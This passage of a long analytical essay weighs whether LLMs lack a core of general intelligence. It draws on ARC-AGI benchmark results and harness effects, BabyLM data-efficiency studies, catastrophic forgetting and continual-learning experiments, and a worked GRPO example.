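Chollet's measure is an average over many tasks. Without its weighting terms, each task contributes

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts on the task, and experience is the relevant information it gets from training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the training examples don't explain. All three depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, and both start with 1,000 bits of relevant knowledge. If the first needs 1,000 bits of experience and the second needs a million, the first scores about 500 times as high.

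Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so a practical test has to control for knowledge and experience in other ways. It should require only knowledge that everyone has, and nobody should be able to practise for it. If developers know what kind of task is coming, they can train the system for it, and the score then reflects training that the test doesn't account for. Chollet therefore wants tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system.

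*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Defining intelligence as efficient learning also leaves open whether it has a core, because a learner might be efficient thanks to one excellent procedure or thanks to many reusable parts and a good way of combining them.

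### An example puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic ideas of objects, shape and number, which people have from early childhood.

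In one puzzle from the public training set, every input is a 3×3 grid and every output is a 9×9 grid. One input is black except for yellow cells in the top left, top right and bottom middle. In its output, the top-left, top-right and bottom-middle 3×3 blocks are copies of the input, and the other six blocks are black. Another input has red cells in the middle right, bottom left and bottom right. Its output has copies of the input in those three positions and is black everywhere else.

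The hidden rule, which most people see quickly, is to replace each coloured cell with a copy of the whole input and each black cell with a black block. The 3×3 test input is orange except for black cells in the top middle, the centre and the bottom right. The answer is a 9×9 grid with black blocks in those three positions and copies of the orange pattern in the other six. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, and there are 10⁸¹ ways to colour a grid of that size with ten colours, so a random guess will almost certainly fail.

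### The two static versions

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reviews their history. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. When LeGris and colleagues tested more than 1,700 people in 2024, the average participant solved 64% of the harder public puzzles, but almost every puzzle was solved by at least one person.

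The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, progress then stalled until 2024. LLMs did worse, even as developers made them much larger. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and the far more capable GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024.

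Two methods raised scores that had stalled. One was test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on each new puzzle's examples, along with rotated and recoloured copies, before it answers. It reached 53.5% in the 2024 competition. The other was step-by-step reasoning. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The foundation later estimated that the larger run cost about $4,500 per puzzle. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% for about $7 per puzzle.

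The foundation released a harder version in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists design goals that include keeping the grid format, removing puzzles that a program could solve by near-trivial means, and testing every puzzle on people. The new puzzles combine several rules or give shapes a symbolic meaning, and take people about five minutes. More than 400 untrained people took part in the testing, and their average score was about 60%. Every puzzle was solved by at least two of them. At launch, LLMs without step-by-step reasoning scored 0%, and reasoning models scored a few per cent.

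*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, gives the best result as 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. The winning team, from NVIDIA, generated artificial puzzles and trained a fairly small LLM on them. Larger commercial models soon did much better, and Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the competition's grand prize in December 2026 with 91.25%. Three other teams passed the 85% threshold, although all entries had to run offline.

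### The interactive version

In the static puzzles, the solver has all the evidence from the start and can check any number of possible rules against the examples without penalty. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, instead consists of small video games. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do, which object the player controls, or how to win. The player has to use moves to find out, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones.

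The designers tried to make each game new. They avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and compared each game with the others. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. The designers also made the 110 hidden games different from the 25 public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier versions.

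The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person finishes them all.

The scoring rewards efficient learning. If a fairly good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores about (h/a)² for that level, and later levels count for more. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. One that finished every level of every game with four times as many actions would score only 6.25%, so a very low score does not always mean that a model solved almost nothing. The scoring does not penalise thinking between moves, which favours machines that can reason at length before each move.

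At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the major models, at 0.5%. A simple network that learned which actions would change the picture had scored 12.58% in a preview competition the year before, though on only three hidden games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a study of 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%.

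Much of the later improvement came from the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported the effect of preserving reasoning and condensing the record on its GPT-5.6 Sol model. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six once it could keep its reasoning.

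In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, on games the public had never seen. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track what was happening. The best adapter run cost about $19,000 for the set's 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, compared with the $13 to $21 or so per game that ARC Prize had paid its human testers.

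According to Faisal, by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. In the separate offline competition, which limits computing power, the winning team scored 72.56%.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Static grids | Harder static grids | Games without instructions |
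| Human results | Average of 64% on the harder public puzzles | Average of about 60% | At least two of ten testers finish each game |
| Early AI results | About 20% for the 2020 competition winner, 0% for GPT-3 | 0% for plain LLMs, a few per cent for reasoning models | 0.5% for the best LLM |
| Later AI results | 96% (February 2026) | 91.25% (December 2026) | 100% with the adapter, 81.2% with the standard harness (December 2026) |

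### Very small networks

Some tiny networks have also done well on the static puzzles, without the knowledge an LLM gets from text. In June 2025, the company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large LLM. Its design, loosely based on the brain, combines a slow module meant for planning with a fast one for detailed work. The network repeatedly passes its draft answer through these modules, improving it each time. The company reported a score of about 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the foundation measured 32% on hidden ones.

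In August 2025, ARC Prize published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an ablation study that removed or replaced one part of the model at a time and measured the effect. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of the full model, so the brain-like hierarchy contributed little to the result. This weakens the case that the hierarchy is a missing idea. Repeated refinement mattered much more, since accuracy fell from 39% to 19% without it. The rotated and recoloured copies of each puzzle were also essential.

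HRM's skills were also less general than its score suggests. It trained on the examples from the puzzles it would be tested on, though not on the hidden answers. It learned a separate label for each puzzle, so it could not attempt a new one without more training. When the foundation trained it only on the test puzzles' examples, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when trained on the full set. Most of its success therefore came from fitting each puzzle separately, which is a form of test-time training.

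Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, then simplified the design. Her Tiny Recursive Model has a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. The network alternates between updating its working notes and updating its current answer. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and her paper won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. In her ablations on difficult Sudoku puzzles, the largest gain came from training the network through a whole cycle of updates instead of only the last steps, which raised accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

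Even a special recursive design may be unnecessary. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small, fairly standard transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The transformer matched both recursive models on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It also trained on the test puzzles' examples, and Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

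These results support one part of Steven Byrnes's position, because they show that a system can learn some abstract rules on one graphics card without training on internet text. But the ablations suggest that the performance came from ordinary techniques such as repeated refinement and varied copies of the data, and the networks can solve only this type of puzzle. Their low scores on ARC-AGI-2 suggest that they had not learned a general way to combine rules. By late 2026, another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, so the limit of such networks is still unclear.

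Very different methods also solve some of the puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program that uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, much as in Solomonoff's theory, and narrows the search with hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVIDIA's 2025 winner, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The two methods evidently solve partly different puzzles, as we would expect if the ensemble view were right. But designers can build a useful ensemble for one test even if a single better method exists.

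### Whether training replaced the ability

The rapid improvement on each version has two possible explanations. The first is that current AI systems could already learn unfamiliar tasks, or could with a few additions. The second is that developers trained them on so many similar puzzles that the tests stopped measuring learning.

There is good evidence that developers have trained models specifically for the static versions. OpenAI said it had trained o3 on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without naming the test or saying which colours the numbers represented. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours used in the test. *ARC-AGI-3* infers that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. It also describes how a developer could go further by having a model invent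 puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of such puzzles, little in the hidden set would be truly new to the model.

This would make a high score much less impressive by Chollet's definition, because practice counts as experience. But knowing the colours does not reveal the rule of a hidden puzzle. A person would also improve after a few hundred practice puzzles, and we would not conclude that they had stopped reasoning. The foundation's evidence shows that models were familiar with the test, but not how much their scores depended on that familiarity.

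The harness comparisons on ARC-AGI-3 are more informative, because the weights stay the same. Targeted training cannot by itself explain why GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The better harness contained no advice about the games and only let the model keep its earlier reasoning. This fits the layered view well. On that view, developers should be able to get more out of a trained network by adding memory. The result also shows that low scores in spring 2026 were poor evidence of a missing core, because they partly reflected a lack of memory rather than an inability to learn.

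Other harnesses contain more human help, and a person who supplies a good strategy may be doing part of the learning for the model. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that instructs the model to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the official test. These scores are harder to compare than those for GPT-6 Astra, because the public games are easier and available to designers, and because Zeng and colleagues reran weak games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. In an earlier trial, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

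*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that does more of this work itself. It runs a compressed open LLM on a single graphics card, tries short sequences of moves, and records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public competition leaderboard. Its weights did not change during the games, so all the learning took place in the context and the files. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. That fairly describes the engineering, but all the choices build on one general-purpose LLM, so it does not establish that intelligence itself is an ensemble.

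Perception complicates the comparison with people, who see a picture where a model may receive 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) contends that perception, rather than planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could play some games very well through the same interface once it had a suitable strategy. If perception is a large part of the difficulty, low scores are weaker evidence about learning, and part of the later improvement may come from models reading grids better.

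Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on imitation ARC-AGI-3 games. The model's result came more than five months after the benchmark's launch, long enough to produce many such games. Practising on them might teach a model useful general habits, such as testing one key at a time, as well as tricks specific to the format. But GPT-6 Astra still had to work out rules it had not seen in the hidden games, and it often did so in fewer moves than people needed. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can only fill in ready-made templates, unless the templates are so abstract that combining them amounts to learning.

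The evidence is still limited to small, well-defined games. The rules never change, each level ends with a clear sign of success, and a player can learn what matters in a few minutes. A system could master such games and still be slow to learn a profession, where feedback is late and ambiguous.

### Chollet's changes of view

Chollet used to be among the best-known critics of LLMs. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls his remark in a June 2024 interview that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. In the same interview, Chollet complained that companies had stopped publishing their best research and that LLMs were drawing attention away from other ideas. At the time, he thought LLMs mostly retrieved and recombined patterns from their training data.

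After o3's result six months later, he wrote that o3 showed a new ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks and that people would need to revise their intuitions about AI. He did not consider it AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. In 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five. That December, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that reasoning systems were comparable in importance to the invention of LLMs, but that AGI would still need new ideas.

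*ARC-AGI-3*, the paper on the benchmark Chollet designed, keeps his original judgement of LLMs that do not reason step by step. It credits reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but says this ability depends on how well their training covers the subject and on exact feedback about what is correct. Chollet has therefore moved partway towards the layered view. He accepts that developers added something essential to LLMs with the reasoning models of late 2024, but thinks something essential is still missing. GPT-6 Astra's success a few months after the paper weakens the claim about coverage, because the hidden games were designed to be unlike any available examples. It does not weaken the claim about feedback, because the games show clearly when a player has completed a level.

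### What a new version could show

Models did badly when each version launched, even after they had nearly mastered the previous one. In February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and a month later no leading LLM reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Low scores at launch are partly a result of how the designers choose tasks, since they look for ones that are easy for people and hard for AI. The early harness's poor memory lowered the scores further. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that skill at one kind of puzzle does not transfer to the next.

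The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can invent new ideas instead of only applying known ones. The most useful results will come from models that finished training before their developers could learn about the format. If such a model, with ordinary memory and no advice from people, learned the new tasks about as efficiently as humans on its first attempt, it would be hard to argue that LLMs lack a general way to learn. A near-perfect score a year later would be much weaker evidence, because developers would have had time to prepare their models for the test.

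The layered view would lose support if models with good memory failed at launch on tasks that most people learn in minutes, and later models improved only after training on close imitations. The evidence against it would be stronger if that training didn't improve performance on other unfamiliar tasks. The strict ensemble view predicts this pattern, and would lose support if training on one family of puzzles made models much faster at learning an unrelated one. To find out, developers would have to disclose what they trained on, or researchers would have to train models themselves on some families of tasks and hold back others.

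## Learning from little data and learning after training

The puzzle tests measure how well a system learns over a few minutes. People who think LLMs lack the core of general intelligence more often point to aspects of slower learning. One is sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per unit of data. Another is continual learning, the ability to learn lastingly from new experience after the main training ends, without losing earlier skills. A new employee needs both, because she has only a few months of experience to learn from and must remember what she learned months later.

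Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related distinction between short-term fluid intelligence, which is the ability to adapt to something new during a task, and long-term fluid intelligence, which is closer to sample efficiency over an extended period of learning. He thinks AI systems are relatively better at short-term adaptation, which fits their success at ARC-AGI-3.

### How much language children and models need

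Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLMs typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many words and still do worse than people on many tests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) estimates that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when they handle grammar much as adults do. A training set of 10 trillion words is 200,000 times as large.

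That ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the model also learns law, chemistry and programming from its text. Children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, which a word count leaves out. A fairer test would give models about as many words as a child hears and measure only what a child could learn from them.

In the BabyLM challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. The standard dataset includes transcripts of conversations with children, film subtitles, children's stories and articles in simple English. Since 2025 the rules have also limited how many times entrants can train a model on the same text, usually to ten. This is still more repetition than a child gets, since a child hears most sentences only once.

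The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The parents of the boy are late" and "The parents of the boy is late". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin and colleagues compare the results:

| Learner | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, which only predicts the next word | 100 million words | 75% |
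| GPT-BERT, which also fills in missing words | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |

GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 round, comes fairly close to the human score. But training it on ten times as much text only reduced its errors from 19% to 14%, and models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "The girl who is laughing is tall" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Moving the first instead gives "Is the girl who laughing is tall?" Children learn the correct rule, while a GPT-2 model trained on up to 50 million words does barely better than chance on such questions.

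*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that changes to the network's design or to its prediction task work best. One of the 2025 winners, for example, trained mostly on the missing words it was worst at predicting. Presenting easy text before hard text, as parents and schools do, remained the most popular idea but brought no consistent gain. Models also did no better when they learned from pictures as well as text, or from a larger model acting as a teacher. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) therefore folded the separate tracks for these two methods into the main ones.

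Progress has been slow since GPT-BERT. In 2025 the best entry in the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the organisers' baseline versions of GPT-BERT reached 63.0. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the best grammar scores posted by 6 May 2026 for the new round's three official languages, which were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. The paper's French model scored 85.97%, but on a different test.

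Grammar scores also make these models look more capable than they are. Some match a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama on BLiMP but fall well short of it on broader tests of understanding, and they can barely hold a conversation. Salhan and colleagues (2025) asked small models what they liked to do in summer. The sample replies in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* include a repetition of the question and "The months are hotter and colder."

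One hundred million words are too few for a model to become good at in-context learning, which is a more serious limitation for the core hypothesis. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mechanisms needed for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If in-context learning is a learned core, as some supporters of the layered view suspect, current methods need far more language to produce it than any child hears.

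### Whether the gap is fundamental

Abram Demski used to think that needing so much data might be a basic flaw of deep learning, but he changed his mind when he read about BabyLM. He says models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters can reach about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with some changes to the design and more passes over the data. He expects companies to adopt similar methods when they run short of data. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen replied by asking whether Demski was saying that this approach does much worse.

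BabyLM shows that better methods can reduce the amount of data a model needs, so the thousandfold or ten-thousandfold gap is not fixed. But GPT-2 is a very low standard compared with either a five-year-old or a current LLM, and the slow progress since 2024 gives little reason to think that small changes will close the rest of the gap. The best argument on Demski's side is that hardly anyone has tried. Only 15 teams took part in 2025, with academic budgets, while the large companies have had plenty of text and little reason to use less of it.

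Demski also argues that larger models learn more from the same data. He compares today's LLMs to a parrot that has read the whole internet, and suggests that a bigger brain might generalise better. A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 gives an idea of how much size can do. They estimated the average prediction error of a model with N weights, after training on D tokens, as

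1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

The first term is the part of text that no model can predict. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. By this formula, a model with a billion weights has an error of about 2.39 after 100 billion tokens. A model a hundred times larger reaches the same error with about 12 billion tokens. But even an infinitely large model would need about 8 billion, roughly a hundred times as much language as a five-year-old has heard, because size doesn't affect the third term.

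Other researchers have since corrected the formula's constants, but the corrections make little difference to this comparison. The formula describes one kind of network trained in one way, so it doesn't limit what better methods could achieve. It does suggest that answering Benson-Tilsen will require a change in how models learn, though larger models would help.

### Why new training damages old skills

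Developers could in principle keep training a model after its release, so that it learns from its work. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first described in small networks in 1989. When a network trains only on new material, it often loses much of what it had learned before.

A network with two weights shows why. Suppose it multiplies its first input by one weight and its second input by the other, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1.

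1. The old task is to answer 1 when the inputs are (1, 0). The network does this correctly.
2. The new task is to answer 3 when the inputs are (1, 1). The network answers 2, which is too low.
3. Both inputs contributed to the mistake, so gradient descent raises both weights equally, until each is 1.5. The network now answers 3.
4. On the old task, the network now answers 1.5 instead of 1. It has forgotten.

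Weights of 1 and 2 would have solved both tasks. Gradient descent didn't find them because nothing in the new example indicated that the first weight was already right. If the training had included the old example, the error on it would have pushed the first weight back to 1. The new task would also have done no damage if it had used only the second input. *Local Support Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that an update to a network layer changes the layer's response to every earlier input that overlaps with the update. In an LLM, every skill draws on many of the same weights, so some overlap is almost inevitable.

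People forget too, but usually more gradually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a common explanation from neuroscience, in which the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, quickly stores new memories in fairly separate groups of neurons, while the cortex changes slowly. LLMs have no counterpart to the hippocampus.

### How developers avoid the problem

The simplest workaround is to put new information in the prompt, where it cannot damage the weights. Several models can take in one or two million tokens at once, and two million tokens is about 25 novels. For anything longer, the software around a model can save notes to a database and retrieve the relevant ones later. This is how chatbots seem to remember their users. But the model does not get better at understanding its notes, and it can use only the ones the search finds.

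Developers also retrain their models from time to time. They collect feedback and new data, then train, test and release a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that because training is separate from use, a model doesn't learn while people are using it, but safety testers can examine the same fixed model that the public will use. Developers don't have to retrain from scratch, since mixing some older material into the new data limits how much the model forgets. For small changes, they often freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

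Together, these methods let AI systems learn a great deal after their initial training, but they work less well for knowledge that matters to only one office or project. A company is unlikely to retrain a model because one laboratory prepares its slides in an unusual way, and a note about the slides may not convey what an experienced technician sees in them.

### Experiments with updating the weights

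In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested continual learning by teaching 20 invented facts, one after another, to a version of the open model Qwen3 with 4 billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model then had to repeat this fact and also use it, for instance by working out that a Zorvathine container could not hold liquid nitrogen.

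When each lesson repeated a single sentence, the model correctly answered only 1% of the questions about earlier facts by the end. When each lesson had 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46%. With distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt, it answered between 13% and 31%. The original model, graded more leniently, got 91% right when it had the relevant fact in its prompt.

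How well the model remembered a fact depended mostly on how it learned the later ones. If the later lessons used varied examples, it correctly answered about 46% of the questions on the first fact, however it had learned that fact. If they used repetition, it correctly answered only about 8%. Even when the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, the sentence stating the fact typically kept 69% of the increase in probability from training. At least some of the forgetting is therefore a failure to use knowledge the model still has.

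Rehearsal is the most reliable remedy for forgetting so far. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model trained on a series of tasks kept 19.3% of the first task after five more updates, but 84.8% if it also trained on old material alongside the new. Even with rehearsal, it recalled only 31.0% of the 3,000 facts in the series, about half the 61.2% it recalled when trained on them all at once. A larger model with 8 billion weights did better on a series of six tasks, keeping at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on every earlier task and improving on some.

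*Local Support Learning* tries to do without the old material by restricting each update to affect mainly the kind of input the new task uses. On models with up to 7 billion weights, it reports full learning of the new tasks with no loss in mathematics, coding or following instructions. If this holds for the largest models and for hundreds of updates in a row, it would remove much of the problem. However, making updates overlap less is not always enough. O'Neill and colleagues reduced the overlap with another method, but this did not clearly improve the model's memory.

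Other researchers have changed the network's design. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a network some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, a little like the hippocampus and cortex. Its test model, HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models were probably just forgetting "a little bit less". He added that people still had to prepare the models' data, whereas a human learner decides what in a new experience is worth learning.

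An experiment from November 2026 goes some way towards that. Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights access to them and to its own graded mathematics answers. According to Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, the model found an internal pattern that distinguished its finished answers from those that had run out of space, then weakened that pattern. This raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems. Downes (2026), commenting on the paper in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may one day see it as a turning point. Impressively, the model diagnosed its own fault, but the repair mostly let it use mathematics it had already learned. Learning an unfamiliar subject this way would be much harder.

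### The dispute over continual learning

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever later agreed. Patel's reason is that most jobs consist of many small skills that vary between workplaces. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this reply overlooks what makes people valuable, which is that nobody has to build a training programme for every such task.

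Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The published experiments from that year fall short of this, since most involve small models and short series of updates, but the companies may have better unpublished methods. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that learning in the weights is closer than most people assume.

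Others doubt that companies need to change the weights at all. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He expects models with better access to a user's files and history to adapt quickly enough. A commenter under Patel's essay argues that companies can also make up for slow learning by running many copies of a model. If an AI needs a thousand times as much experience as a person but has ten thousand copies at work, the copies together may learn a job faster than a person would. The commenter admits that this fails for something like winning a war, which the copies cannot practise in parallel.

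Steven Byrnes rejects the idea that notes and long prompts could replace changes to the weights. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), he argues that a model cannot acquire continual learning by imitating people. A person who studies a subject for months changes the connections in her brain. To imitate her with fixed weights, a model would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary activity alone.

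The discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* includes a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that went beyond the books. His reason is that the concepts build on one another, and a network passes each token through a limited number of layers. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrices and how to multiply them, and it would have to work this out again from the text for every token it wrote. He argues that notes would not help because they would be as unintelligible to the model as the textbooks.

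One commenter replies that notes help a model more than Byrnes allows. When the model writes down a conclusion, the result of its last layer becomes an input to its first, so there is no fixed limit on the number of steps. Reinforcement learning could also teach the model to write explanations that are especially easy for it to use. Byrnes answers that no explanation, however good, could convey the whole subject within the available layers.

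That seems too strong as a general claim. A good definition lets a reader use an idea without reviewing everything behind it, which is largely how mathematics became manageable for people. GPT-6 Astra also did far better at ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, even though its weights never changed. But the ARC-AGI-3 games require only a few new concepts, and Byrnes could well be right about subjects with dozens of them. Nobody had run his experiment at the time of the discussion, and it would be expensive because a lot of science and computing depends on linear algebra.

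Byrnes also warns readers not to infer from his conclusion that LLMs are stupid or that they cannot reach superintelligence. He excludes systems that keep running gradient descent on new data, because their learning would come from the training code and not from anything the model had picked up by imitation. If rehearsal or another method of updating weights succeeded, that would therefore not contradict his argument.

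### A core or one more layer

Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually, as in-context learning did after GPT-3 made it famous, and thinks it could take another five to ten years to reach human level. He expects rival companies to copy each advance, so that none gains a large lead. This is what the layered view predicts. If Byrnes's version of the missing-core view is right, the solution is more likely to be a different learning algorithm that also needs much less data.

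One way to tell them apart is to test whether a single change improves learning in every domain. Researchers could take two copies of a model, apply the change to one, and teach both an invented language, an unfamiliar board game, a laboratory technique and the software of a company new to them. They would count the examples each copy needed to reach a given standard in each subject, then retest it on that subject after it had learned the others. If the changed copy needed, say, a tenth of the examples in all four subjects and lost none of what it had learned, that would be strong evidence against the ensemble view. If it improved only at the language, the change would look like one more specialised tool.

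The evidence so far is closer to the second result. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several ways of adapting a model as its world changed. Prompt-based methods fitted each new stage quickly but did worse on later ones, while reinforcement learning was best at absorbing changed facts but performed worse when its rewards were unreliable. The paper concludes that continual learning "is not a single capability". Among the 2025 BabyLM entries, the models that processed language most like people were mostly not the ones that scored best on language tasks. Rehearsal helps prevent forgetting across many kinds of material, but it doesn't make the model learn faster.

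These results cover only the methods people have tried, and a better one might still do everything at once. Even a uniform improvement would not decide between the missing-core and layered views, because both allow for general improvements. It would help to try the same change on a new network trained on only as much data as a child gets. If that network also learned about as fast as a child, the change would be a strong candidate for the core. If the change worked only on models already trained on trillions of words, it would be another layer, and much of the fast learning would come from that earlier training.

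## Whether later training adds ability or releases it

The layered view holds that pretraining already gives a network the essential mechanism of general intelligence, and that post-training mostly directs it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a good test of this, because it turned chatbots into reasoning models while giving them very little new information about the world. If it only makes models use abilities they already had, that supports the layered view, whereas new abilities would mean that pretraining was less complete than the view suggests.

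The first result would only partly support the layered view. If post-training can only release abilities that pretraining put in, its gains should stop once it has released all the useful ones. People who think a core is missing expect a ceiling of this kind.

### One round of training

Developers use many versions of reinforcement learning. In a common one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a round works as follows:

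1. The model attempts one problem several times, say eight. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
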